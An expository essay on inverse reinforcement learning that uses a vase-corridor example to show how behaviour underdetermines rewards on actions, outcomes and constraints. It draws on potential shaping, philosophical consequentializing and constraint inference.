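| Outcome reward | 2.547 | 0 | 2.441 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0 | 0.244 |
| Half of each | 1.326 | 0 | 1.221 | −0.977 | 0.122 | 0 | 0.122 |
| Doubled act penalty, whole vase unwelcome | −2.336 | 0 | −2.441 | −4.639 | −0.244 | 0 | −0.244 |

So her behaviour in the corridor does not even show whether she likes the vase. A robot with the last reward in the table would walk through the corridor just as she does. If it could break the vase without walking through the corridor, such as by nudging the stand, it would have a reason to do so.

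### Two penalties with the same numbers

The table has no separate row for the causation penalty because its entries in this corridor would be the same as the act penalty's.

This ambiguity is deeper than the one between act and outcome. If the observer knew her true reward for each action in each state of the corridor, he could tell the act penalty from the outcome reward, because the first gives −2.197 for "short" and the second gives 0.244. He still couldn't tell whether she minds the movement or minds being the one who breaks the vase. Even a perfect IRL method wouldn't settle this, since it could return only those rewards.

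Chance does not necessarily help tell the two rules apart. Suppose the short way broke the vase on only 80% of trips. With a causation penalty of 2.747 for each breakage, her average penalty for going the short way would be 0.8 × 2.747 = 2.197, and an act penalty of 2.197 would again lead to the same choices. The penalties on a particular trip would differ, since the causation penalty applies only if the vase breaks. But she has to choose before she knows whether it will break, so only the average affects her choice.

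The causation penalty also depends on what would have happened had she done nothing, which the corridor leaves out because at the start she can only go short or long. A list of rewards for the available actions cannot include that comparison. Two people with the same list could therefore disagree about what counts as causing a breakage, and their behaviour would differ only outside the corridor.

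### How behaviour can refute a reward on states

A reward on states alone has to meet a condition that a reward on actions does not. Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues gives it. If the reward depends only on the state, the formula must produce the same number for every action in that state. Choose one action a₀ for comparison and subtract its version of the formula from that of each other action a. The term v(s) cancels, leaving

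λ × [ln π(a|s) − ln π(a₀|s)] = γ × [average v after a − average v after a₀]

A reward on states alone fits the behaviour if and only if some v satisfies this equation for every action in every state. Under such a reward, wherever she takes one action more often than another, the difference must come from where the two actions lead.

Suppose the corridor has no vase and divides around a pillar. Both branches lead to the same next state, and she goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. The left-hand side of the equation is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The right-hand side is zero for any v, because the next state is the same, so no reward on states alone can account for her behaviour. A reward on actions can account for it, with −0.223 for left and −1.609 for right.

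The observer needs enough trips to be sure of the percentages. Someone with no preference would go left on at least 8 of 10 trips about 5% of the time, but would practically never go left on at least 80 of 100.

Actions with different effects can also refute a reward on states, if the equations contradict each other. Suppose she sometimes enters the original corridor from the north end and sometimes from the south. From either end, the short way breaks the vase and the long way spares it. She takes the long way 90% of the time from the north but only 60% from the south. The northern trips require v(intact) − v(broken) to be 2.441, and the southern ones require it to be 0.451. No single value satisfies both equations, so she must care about something besides the state of the vase.

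A reward on actions fits again, with a penalty of 2.197 on the short way from the north and 0.405 from the south. Such a reward is irrefutable because it may set a different penalty for the same movement in every state. If she disliked walking through equally everywhere, the percentage would be the same from both ends, so these trips refute that rule too. The theorem therefore implies that no behaviour can refute the general claim that she prefers some actions to others in some situations, but behaviour can still refute some simple rules about a movement, including the act penalty as a person might state it in words.

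When no reward on states can explain behaviour exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest taking the v that comes closest to satisfying the equations, so that the reward depends on actions as little as possible. In the example with two ends, this gives a difference of 1.446 between an intact and a broken vase. It leaves a dislike of the short way from the north, worth 0.896, and an equally strong liking for it from the south. If the real reason is that she is usually in a hurry when she comes from the south, neither the dislike nor the liking describes her well.

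Because of this asymmetry, a good fit is stronger evidence for a reward on states than for a reward on actions. In the house with ten states and four actions in each, a reward on states has to satisfy 30 equations with ten unknowns, which is impossible for most policies. If one does fit her policy, that is good reason to think she cares about states. A reward on actions would have fitted whatever she did, so its fit is no evidence that she cares about the actions themselves.

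This reasoning doesn't help in the original corridor, which gives only one equation, 2.197 = 0.9 × (v(intact) − v(broken)). An equation of this form has a solution for any percentage. If she had taken the short way nine times in ten, the solution would have been a preference for broken vases. The corridor is therefore too small for the outcome reward to fail the test of Theorem 5.

### Potential shaping

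The freedom to choose v has a close relative in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer knows the reward and may want to add hints that help an agent learn faster. A careless hint can change what the agent ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which additions are safe. Their answer is *potential shaping*, which adds

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

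to the reward for each step, where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. The additions cancel along any path. The agent receives γΦ of the next state at one step and gives back Φ of that same state at the following step, when the discount has made the two equal. Only −Φ of the first state is left, and that is the same whatever she does. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any other change may lead to worse behaviour in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment.

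Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that every reward function that fits a softmax policy is a shaped version of λ ln π(a|s), with −v as the potential. In the corridor, shaping turns the act penalty into the outcome reward. Let Φ be −2.441 while the vase is whole and zero once it is broken. A person who takes the long way then gets an extra 0.244 at every step for ever, which adds up to 2.441 after discounting. If she takes the short way, she gets an extra 2.441 at once and nothing afterwards. Both ways gain the same amount, so shaping doesn't change her choice. "Short" now earns −2.197 + 2.441 = 0.244, and "long" and staying with a whole vase each earn 0.244. These are the entries for the outcome reward.

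This seems to conflict with the fact that a robot with the act penalty and a robot with the outcome reward behave differently when the vase is in a cupboard. If shaping is harmless in every environment, it should not be able to turn one robot's reward into the other's.

Shaping has to be calculated again for each environment. When the vase is in the cupboard, "short" no longer breaks it, so the shaping term for "short" is 0.244 instead of 2.441. The shaped act penalty then gives −1.953 for "short" and 0.244 for "long". The gap is still 2.197, so the robot still goes round. The outcome reward gives 0.244 for both, so its robot has no reason to avoid the empty spot. The shaped act penalty and the outcome reward are equal only where the short way breaks the vase.

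An observer can therefore treat shaping as a harmless difference, like a change of units, if he only wants to predict what she will do in the corridor. But it is a mistake to pick whichever reward is convenient, restate it as a rule about movements or vases, and give that rule to a robot that will work elsewhere.

### Agents that choose without noise

All of this assumes softmax choice. If she were a strict maximiser who always took the long way, the act penalty p and the reward w for each step with a whole vase would only have to satisfy p + 9w ≥ 0 instead of p + 9w = 2.197. With w = 0, a penalty of 0.001 or 1,000 would fit. So would a penalty of 5 with w = −0.5, which means she dislikes the whole vase.

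A reward on actions alone can always fit an agent's behaviour. It can give a reward of 1 for the action she takes in each state and 0 for any other. No plan can earn more than 1 at any step, so her behaviour is optimal. Cao and colleagues mention such rewards as an example of how little can be said about an agent who chooses without noise.

For such agents, potential shaping covers only some of the reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged. In a particular environment, many other changes also have no effect on behaviour, such as raising the act penalty from 0.001 to 1,000. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extended the result of Ng, Harada and Russell by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

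### What more data can make precise

Researchers have recently mostly accepted this ambiguity and asked what they can still estimate. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) restate the family of compatible rewards and select the one with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the person visits each state and takes each action. They prove how fast an estimate of that reward improves as the record grows, and they state that selecting it does not remove the ambiguity. A longer record would bring the observer closer to the selected reward, which need not be the person's own.

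Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of features and identify the changes in the weights that no demonstration can detect. In the corridor, with one weight for the act and one for the whole vase, adding 9 to the act penalty and taking 1 from the per-step reward for the whole vase leaves every prediction the same. They show that the undetectable changes don't depend on the person's actual weights, so it would be equally hard to infer the preferences of a person who loved vases and a person who hated them. Their main result is that the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error excludes undetectable changes, so an estimate could have zero error and still have the wrong sign for the person's preference about vases.

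Some quantities are the same under every reward that fits the behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference in value between two policies is one of them, as long as the environment stays the same. In the corridor, always taking the long way is worth 2.197 more than always taking the short way, whether one calculates the difference from the act penalty, the outcome reward or the logarithm of the policy. The observer can therefore rank robots for use in this corridor by her standards without knowing whether those standards concern actions or outcomes.

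To name a single reward, the observer needs a convention, and a common one in economics sets the reward of one reference action in each state to zero. Kang describes this as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. In the corridor, however, it affects the answer. Each final state has only one action, staying put, so the convention sets the reward for staying to zero whether the vase is whole or broken. If "long" is the reference action at the start, the result is exactly the act penalty. An observer who read that result as a finding about her would conclude that she doesn't care about the vase, when his own convention had assumed it. Cao and colleagues prove that observing her under a second discount factor or in suitably different surroundings can settle such questions without such a convention.

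### States she never visits

The free numbers v(s) account for all the ambiguity only if she visits every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that otherwise the reward is fixed only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to its values for states and actions that never occur. If the house has a locked cellar containing a second vase, her reward for breaking that vase could be −1,000 or +1,000, and her behaviour upstairs would be the same. Belomestny and colleagues likewise require a reward to reproduce her policy only in the states she visits in the long run.

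A softmax agent eventually tries every available action, so in theory a state goes unvisited only if she cannot reach it. Actual records may be too short to include her rare choices. If the short way were worth 10 less to her than the long way, she would take it about once in 22,000 trips, and an observer with 10,000 trips would probably never see it. The formula would then give the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, although her real dislike is finite. He could conclude that the gap was large, but not how large, even if he knew λ.

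Some of the states that matter to a robot with her values are ones she has never faced. She has never walked past an empty spot where the vase used to be, and she has never seen a cat about to knock it over. If the model of her house includes those two states, her recorded behaviour is consistent with any rewards there. The act penalty, the causation penalty and the outcome reward each assign rewards to those states by extending a rule from the corridor, but she has made no choice in either state that could show which extension matches her preferences.

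## Whether an action can be counted as part of the outcome

The act penalty is meant to be a preference about what she does, and the outcome reward a preference about how the world ends up. A well-known three-step argument in moral philosophy implies that these preferences do not really differ.

1. The outcome of an action includes everything that would be true if she took it, and therefore also how things came about.
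2. "The vase is broken, and she broke it by walking through" is then an outcome. It is a different outcome from "the vase is broken, and the cat broke it".
3. Someone who dislikes walking through therefore prefers the outcomes in which she has not walked through. One can restate any other preference about acts in the same way, so they are all preferences about outcomes.

The first step follows standard usage among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that utilitarians, who judge actions by the pleasure and pain they produce, tend to count only what an action causes as part of its outcome. Someone who thinks other things matter too can count more, such as whether the action itself broke a promise. Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) defines an action's outcome as the whole possible world that would exist if the agent performed it. By that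 definition, walking across the empty spot and going round it have different outcomes, even if only the walk differs.

### Storing the last action in the state

The argument has an exact counterpart in the Markov decision process. Let f(s, a) be any reward on actions in states. Now enlarge the description of each state so that it also records the previous state and the action she took there. Each enlarged state x consists of a previous state, a previous action and a current state, and its reward is

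g(x) = f(previous state, previous action)/γ

She now receives the reward for an action one step later, for being in a state that records the action. Dividing the reward by the discount factor γ makes up for the delay.

Her policy stays the same. To see why, suppose that each enlarged state is worth g(x) + V(s), where V(s) is what the current state s was worth under the original reward. If x′ is the next enlarged state, the value of an action is

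g(x) + γ E[g(x′) + V(s′)] = g(x) + f(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] = g(x) + Q(s, a)

The term g(x) concerns a step she has already taken, so it is the same for every action now open to her. It therefore cancels in the softmax rule, and she takes each action with the same probability as before. The value of the enlarged state is then g(x) + V(s), as supposed. A strict maximiser would also choose as before, because adding the same number to every option does not change which is best.

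In the corridor, the act penalty of −2.197 for taking the short way becomes a reward of −2.441 for being in the state "vase broken, just took the short way". She reaches that state one step after the start, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the reward is worth 0.9 × −2.441 = −2.197 at the start. At the following step her last action is "stay", so the penalty does not recur. The construction needs a discount factor above zero, because an agent with a discount factor of zero could still dislike an action but would not care which state came next.

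Both preferences now have the form of a reward on states, but the rewards are different. One is −2.441 for having just taken the short way, and the other is 0.244 for each step that begins with the vase whole. If somebody puts the vase in a cupboard, only the first still makes a robot go round the empty spot. The three-step argument shows that one can write a dislike of walking through as a preference about outcomes in the broad sense, but it gives no reason to think that she wants the vase whole.

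The words "she broke it" in the second step are also a problem, because the enlarged state records only that the vase was whole, that she took the short way and that the vase was then broken. The record would be the same if the stand had been about to collapse anyway. A designer who wants to penalise causing the breakage must therefore add a prediction of what would have happened if she had done nothing.

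### A chair at a garden party

Economists have a practical reason to include the choice in the description of an outcome. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host told her to sit there, but if she has to choose for herself, she takes another chair because rushing for the best one would be rude.

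An observer who records only who sat where will find her inconsistent, since she is glad to have the comfortable chair on one occasion and passes it up on another. Sen calls the final seating the "culmination outcome", and the seating together with how it came about the "comprehensive outcome". Her ranking of comprehensive outcomes is consistent. She most prefers that the host assign her the comfortable chair, next that she have a worse chair, and least that she choose the comfortable chair herself.

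In the vase corridor, "the vase is broken" is a culmination outcome and "the vase is broken because she walked through" is a comprehensive one. A guest's manners are also a preference about an act, in the ordinary sense, and they remain one when the act is counted as part of the outcome. But describing them this way lets us predict that a guest with these manners will accept a good chair from any host and leave it free at any party where guests seat themselves.

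### Recasting every moral theory

Philosophers have taken the redescription furthest in the debate about consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best outcome. In Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Douglas Portmore presents the view as a two-stage procedure that ranks the possible worlds an agent could bring about, then requires her to bring about the highest-ranked one. A moral theory is like a policy, since both specify what to do in each situation, and the ranking of worlds serves as a reward function.

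Many theories seem to reject this view. Some hold that one must keep a promise even if breaking it would do more good. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, gave a simple recipe for recasting such theories, which Brown quotes. The recipe counts whatever features of an action the theory considers relevant among the action's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If it forbids this absolutely, a broken promise has a weight that no amount of anything else can balance. Brown lists both Dreier and Portmore among those who claim, or nearly claim, that one can recast every moral theory this way.

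One version of the recipe starts from the theory's verdicts and ranks the outcome of every permitted action above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. It succeeds because the ranking is derived from the verdicts it is supposed to explain, just as the logarithm of the policy always fits as a reward on actions because it is derived from the choices it is supposed to explain.

The recasting also works in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which an action is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we assume that an action shows proper respect exactly when it produces the most pleasure, utilitarianism becomes a theory about respect. If recasting showed that all preferences about acts are really about outcomes, it would equally show the reverse. In later work, Dreier accepts that the two versions of a theory differ only in notation,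 like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. He had already argued in his 1993 paper that the contrast between theories that give everyone the same aim and theories that give each person their own matters more.

Brown shows that the recipe has limits if consequentialism means that one fixed ranking of worlds determines what is right for everyone. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions, and for each condition he finds familiar theories that violate it.

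The first condition is that two people facing the same possible worlds ought to choose the same one. A theory on which each person ought not to violate rights herself fails this condition. Suppose a woman and her neighbour each face a choice between a world where only she violates a right and a world where only the neighbour does. On that theory, she ought to choose the second world and her neighbour ought to choose the first.

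The second condition is that every situation contains at least one permitted action. A complete ranking of finitely many worlds always has at least one world at the top, but a theory with several absolute prohibitions may leave someone with no way to obey them all.

The third condition is that if one world is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second is never right while the first is available. Brown tests this on a theory that permits any action producing at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. If the available worlds have well-being levels of 80, 100 and 120, the theory permits 100 and 120 but forbids 80. If a world of 60 replaces the world of 120, the theory permits both 80 and 100. The first case implies that 100 ranks above 80, and the second implies that it does not, so no single ranking gives both verdicts.

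A defender of the recipe can let the value of a world depend on who is choosing or on what else was available. Brown replies that many rankings would then fit the same theory. No one ever chooses between a world as it concerns her and a world as it concerns somebody else, so the two can be ranked in any way. He concludes that such theories recognise no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. This is another identification problem for an observer of behaviour, because choices don't determine comparisons that nobody ever has to make.

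### One promise now or five others

Values that depend on the agent and the time are easiest to see in a case about promises. Suppose a person must break one of her promises now to prevent five other promises from being broken. The five are other people's promises in one version of the case, and promises she would break herself later in the other. Many people think she should keep her promise in both versions. The table shows how many broken promises count against a world under each kind of ranking.

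| Broken promises that count | She breaks one now | She keeps it, and five other people break theirs | She keeps it, and breaks five of her own later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, at any time | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Her own, at any time | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Her own, now | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first ranking, she should break the promise in both versions. Under the second, she should keep it when others would otherwise break five, but break it when she would otherwise break five herself. Only under the third should she keep it in both versions. The third ranking must be different for each person and at each moment, since tomorrow it will count only tomorrow's promises.

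Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes an absolute ban on lying as each agent giving infinite disvalue to her own lies. That disvalue must still be tied to a particular time. If her lies were infinitely bad whenever she told them, one lie now and five later would both be infinitely bad, and she could not use the ranking to choose between them.

The act penalty used in inverse reinforcement learning resembles the second ranking, except that it discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for each broken promise, breaking one at each of the next five steps gives a total penalty of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 ≈ 3.69. Breaking one now gives a penalty of 1, so she would break it to prevent the other five. Similarly, a robot with an act penalty for walking through would do so once if that prevented five more such walks soon afterwards.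 It treats its own future movements as results to minimize. No uniform penalty would describe the preference of a person who refused to walk through even then, although a penalty that varied from state to state could still fit her behaviour.

Agent-relative values also make copying ambiguous. Suppose a person prefers worlds in which she doesn't break a vase. If a robot copies her ranking of worlds exactly, it will rank a world lower when she breaks the vase, but not when the robot does. If it copies the rule "I prefer not to break the vase", it will rank a world lower when the robot breaks it. A designer who includes "broken by me" in the outcome therefore has to decide whether "me" refers to the person or the robot once the values are copied.

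Some philosophers object that the recasting gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt held that if a broken promise is bad at all, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that whether an action is right depends on the agent's reasons for taking it, which come from her reasons for preferring its outcome. The two sides agree about what she should do, so her behaviour could not show which of them is right about her reasons.

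### Utility over whole histories

The enlarged state records one past step. If it records all of them, it becomes a *history*, the complete list of states and actions so far, and any behaviour can be redescribed this way. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses this fact in a debate about advanced AI. Some people had argued that a capable system will act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, because otherwise another strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. They inferred that it would pursue goals.

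Shah replied that the inference fails because every policy maximises some utility function over histories. The function gives 1 to an action if the policy would take it after the history so far, and 0 if not. An agent that follows the policy always gets 1, and nothing can do better. (For a person who randomises her actions, the logarithm of the policy can be used as the utility function instead.) Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a utility function that gives 1 for whatever the creature does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies the same reasoning to observation, since any recorded history is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others.

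An explanation that would have fitted any behaviour gives no information about the behaviour that occurred. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but tries to identify what the twitching robot lacks. Describing the robot as a maximiser takes longer than describing its mechanism and predicts its movements no better. On this view, a utility function explains behaviour only if it is simpler than a list of what the agent does. A single weight on unbroken vases meets this standard if it predicts her choices in many rooms, but a separate number for every action in every state does not.

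### A description fixed in advance

Counting her action as part of the outcome makes a claim about her preferences untestable only if the observer can add to the outcome after seeing what she did. If he decides beforehand what counts as an outcome, his claim can turn out to be false. Suppose he describes outcomes only by whether the vase is whole, and claims that she cares about nothing else. Once the vase is in the cupboard, neither route affects it, so he must expect her to take each route half the time. If she still goes round nine times in ten, his claim is false, and he can't add her movements to the description afterwards to make it true.

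The table compares three explanations of ten imaginary trips past the empty spot. The first predicts that she takes the long way 50% of the time, and the second predicts 90%. The third allows her any utility over histories, so it predicts nothing by itself. The table's figure for it assumes that every percentage was equally likely before the trips.

| Explanation | Probability of exactly 9 long ways in 10 | Probability of exactly 5 long ways in 10 |
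|---|---|---|
| She wants the vase whole | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| She dislikes walking through | 38.7% | 0.1% |
| Any utility over histories | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Taking the long way nine times favours the dislike of walking through over the wish for a whole vase by about 40 to 1, while taking it only five times favours the wish for a whole vase by about 165 to 1. The third explanation remains possible after either result, but it fits each one less well than the definite explanation that predicted it.

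The observer still has to choose how to describe the outcomes, and a poor choice can make a sensible person look confused, as with the guest and the chair. The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Offered only home or the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would then be cowardly.

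Maurice's preferences seem circular, but they are not if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome's rule allows this distinction if it is rational to care about cowardice, but not if its only purpose is to make Maurice's choices consistent. To apply the rule, an observer therefore needs a view about what it is rational to care about, and the choices she observes do not provide one. Most people would accept that it can be rational for someone to care whether she has opened another person's letter, even if nothing came of it, but fewer would accept the same about whether she has crossed an empty patch of floor.

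Once the description is fixed, a preference about acts and a preference about outcomes differ in what they depend on. A preference for an outcome depends only on the described state of the world, so she is indifferent between two ways of reaching the same state. If she still prefers one of them, she cares about something the description leaves out. In the vase corridor, "whole" or "broken" is enough of a description, and the outcome reward depends only on that. The act penalty depends on her movement and not on the vase. The causation penalty depends on the vase, on what she did, and on what would have happened if she had done nothing.

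## Other reasons for an action never taken: prohibition, inability, ignorance and error

Explaining her choice by the act penalty, the causation penalty or the outcome reward assumes that she was free to take the short way, knew that she could, and chose according to what she wanted. Any of these assumptions may be false. Someone who never opens other people's letters may dislike opening them, or she may work for the post office and expect to lose her job if she did, or the letters may be in a locked box.

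Explanations of this kind fit the corridor figures exactly. Suppose she has no preference between the two ways, but a house rule lets her take the short way on at most one trip in ten. Without the rule she would take it half the time, so she takes it as often as the rule allows and takes the long way on the other 90% of trips. Or suppose a door on the short way is locked on four trips in five. She takes the short way on half of the remaining trips, which is again one trip in ten. The same is true if the door is always open but she notices it on only one trip in five. She might even want the vase broken, by a margin of 2.197, but be wrong about which way leads through it.

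| Explanation | Share of long ways, vase in place | Vase in a cupboard | Vase in place, obstacle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act penalty | 90% | 90% | no obstacle |
| Causation penalty | 90% | 50% | no obstacle |
| Outcome reward | 90% | 50% | no obstacle |
| House rule about the route | 90% | 90% | 50%, once somebody lifts the rule |
| Locked door | 90% | 90% | 50%, once somebody unlocks it |
| Ignorance of the short way | 90% | 90% | 50%, once somebody tells her |
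| Confusion about the ways | 90% | 50% | 10%, once somebody corrects her |

If she walks round the empty spot nine times in ten, that is evidence against her wanting a whole vase. It doesn't show that she dislikes walking through the spot, because the rule, the door or her ignorance would each produce the same 90%.

### Inferring what is forbidden

Researchers usually model a prohibition as a *constraint*. In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent collects as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, within a limit:

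maximise the expected reward, subject to: expected cost ≤ limit

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference between hard and soft constraints with a limit of three units of energy. Under a hard constraint the agent must stay within three units every time, while under a soft one it may sometimes use more as long as the average is no higher than three. The house rule is a soft constraint that counts each trip the short way as 1 and limits the average to 0.1. Under a hard constraint she would never go the short way, so the one trip in ten rules out a ban that she always obeys.

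Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that Scobee and Sastry introduced in 2020. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the probability of a permitted path increases exponentially with its reward, but forbidden paths have zero probability. The algorithm looks for the set of forbidden states that makes the observed paths most probable, adding one state at a time. A penalty on the size of the set keeps the algorithm from forbidding everything the person happened not to do.

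Suppose the corridor had a third, even longer way, and that walking now took some effort. The known rewards are 0 for the short way, −1 for the long way and −3 for the longest. She takes the long way on all ten trips. If nothing is forbidden, the model gives the long way a probability of 26% on each trip. Forbidding the short way raises this to 88% and makes the ten trips about 200,000 times as probable. Forbidding the longest way raises it to only 27% and makes them 1.4 times as probable. Her avoidance of the short way is stronger evidence of a ban because the short way has a higher known reward. The algorithm therefore forbids the short way first, and if the penalty on size is large enough, it stops there.

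Later methods replace the list of forbidden states with a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to be permitted. They alternate between planning the best route under the constraints inferred so far and tightening those constraints wherever the planned route goes but the demonstrator's did not. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built simulated robot and driving tasks to compare such methods. They had to invent the constraints and train artificial experts to obey them, because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers follow. Their tests can therefore show whether a method recovers a constraint that exists, but not whether real drivers avoid something because of a constraint or because they dislike it.

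### Why the reward has to be known

In the three-way example, the observer had to know the reward for each way before he could infer a ban. Most of these methods also assume that the reward is known. Gaurav and colleagues take it as given for simplicity, because it is difficult to tell whether a person is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. Liu, Luo and colleagues make the assumption so that they can identify the constraint from the data.

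The answer depends largely on this assumption. Suppose the observer's known reward had already included a penalty of 5 for breaking the vase. The long way would then have had a probability of 87% with nothing forbidden, and a ban on the short way would have made the ten trips only 1.2 times as probable. With even a modest penalty on the size of the forbidden set, the algorithm would have found no ban. So constraint inference can find a prohibition if the person's likes and dislikes are already known, but it can't distinguish avoiding the short way because of a prohibition from avoiding it because of a dislike.

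This can still be a reasonable assumption for a delivery driver, whose employer wants parcels delivered quickly and whose detours need an explanation, but it is less reasonable for someone walking around her own house.

Even when the reward is known, more than one constraint can explain the same behaviour. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three different forbidden regions explain the same detour equally well. Researchers usually choose the smallest region that accounts for the behaviour, which is a preference for simple explanations, much like the prior that divided Alice's choice between trains and batteries.

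### A ban compared with a penalty

A ban and a sufficiently large penalty can produce the same behaviour in one place and different behaviour elsewhere. In an example from the 2024 survey, the shortest path earns 10 and passes through a certain state, while the second-shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the second-shortest path. An observer can explain this with either a ban on the state or a penalty on it of slightly more than 1, written as 1 + η. If η is 0.5, the shortest path is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so the expert prefers the other one.

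| Setting | Shortest path, no penalty | Shortest path, with penalty | Second-shortest path | Agent with the ban | Agent with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 − η = 8.5 | 9 | second-shortest | second-shortest |
| New | 10 | 9 − η = 8.5 | 9 − 2η = 8 | second-shortest | shortest |

In the new setting, the second-shortest path yields only 8. The agent with the ban still avoids the state, but the agent with the penalty now goes through it.

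Liu and colleagues use the example to show that a constraint carries over to new settings whatever the rewards there, while the effect of a penalty depends on those rewards. This is an advantage if the expert made the detour to obey a rule, which the agent with the penalty breaks. But if she only mildly disliked the state, she would enter it herself once the detour became worse, so the agent with the ban is too strict. For example, a robot that had learned a ban on the short way would go round the vase even if somebody at the other end of the corridor needed help at once.

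In 2024 Hugessen and colleagues asked whether constraints needed separate treatment. An ordinary IRL method can learn one combined reward, the known reward minus a multiple of the cost, and an agent can then maximise it. According to Liu and colleagues, this makes learning more stable but makes the constraint harder to transfer to new settings. Recovering the constraint from the combined reward requires finding the right multiple, which is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. Liu and colleagues leave open whether this would be simpler than learning the constraint directly.

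### A limit can hide a preference

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the opposite case, where the observer knows the constraint and wants to infer the reward. Its smallest example has one state and two actions, the first earning 0 and the second earning 2. The agent follows the softmax rule with a noise of 1. Without a constraint, it would take the second action 88% of the time. A safety constraint limits that action to 75%, so the agent takes it exactly 75% of the time.

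An observer unaware of the limit would calculate a gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.099, little more than half the true gap. An observer who knew about it could conclude only that the gap was at least 1.099. A gap of 2 or 200 would lead to the same behaviour, because the limit stops the agent from taking the second action any more often.

Without constraints, the behaviour of a softmax agent determines its reward up to potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that more rewards fit the behaviour when a constraint is *binding*, meaning that the agent has reached the limit it sets. Adding any positive multiple of the constraint's cost to a reward that fits gives another reward that fits. The added term makes the restricted action more attractive, but the limit cancels the effect.

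In the corridor with the house rule, every reward of −2.197 or more for the short way predicts the same 90%. She might dislike the short way, be indifferent to it or love it. If the rule had allowed two trips in ten and she had still taken only one, the rule would not have been binding, and the gap of 2.197 would have reflected a real preference. So it helps to know how much a rule allows as well as whether there is one.

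An observer who ignores the constraint can still predict the agent's behaviour as long as the constraint and the environment stay the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under mild conditions, a constrained agent of this kind behaves exactly like an unconstrained one with a modified reward. In their example, the modified reward for the second action is 1.099 instead of 2. Without the limit, the original agent takes the second action 88% of the time, but an agent with the modified reward still takes it 75% of the time. They also show that inferred rewards carry over to every small change in how the environment responds, and to every limit, only if the data determine the reward up to an added constant.

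### Options she did not have

Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, list several ways in which mistaken beliefs about a person lead to wrong conclusions about her values. One is to assume that she could have done something she couldn't. The observer may then infer that she didn't do it because she places a high value on not doing it. In the locked-door example, she doesn't care which way she goes, but an observer who doesn't know about the lock infers that the long way is worth 2.197 more to her. If he records whether the door was open on each trip, he will find that she took the short way on half of the trips when it was open, which indicates no preference.

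Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied such mistakes systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, fuller packet next to it will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

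They simulated a person who had to cross a grid containing lava and chose the best path open to her. A robot then inferred her reward from that path, using a mistaken list of the paths she could have taken. They measured the robot's regret, the reward it lost compared with a robot that had the right list. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| Options the robot assumed | Best option really open to her? | Mean regret |
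|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | yes | 0.04 |
| All her real options and some others | yes | −0.04 |
| Some of her real options and some others | yes | −0.001 |
| All her real options and some others | no | 0.228 |
| Some of her real options and some others | no | 2.059 |

The last kind of mistake can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose she has only two options, one that breaks three vases and one that breaks two, and she takes the second. An observer doesn't know about the first option and wrongly believes that she could have broken one vase or none. To him, she seems to have chosen the most destructive option, so he concludes that she likes breaking vases.

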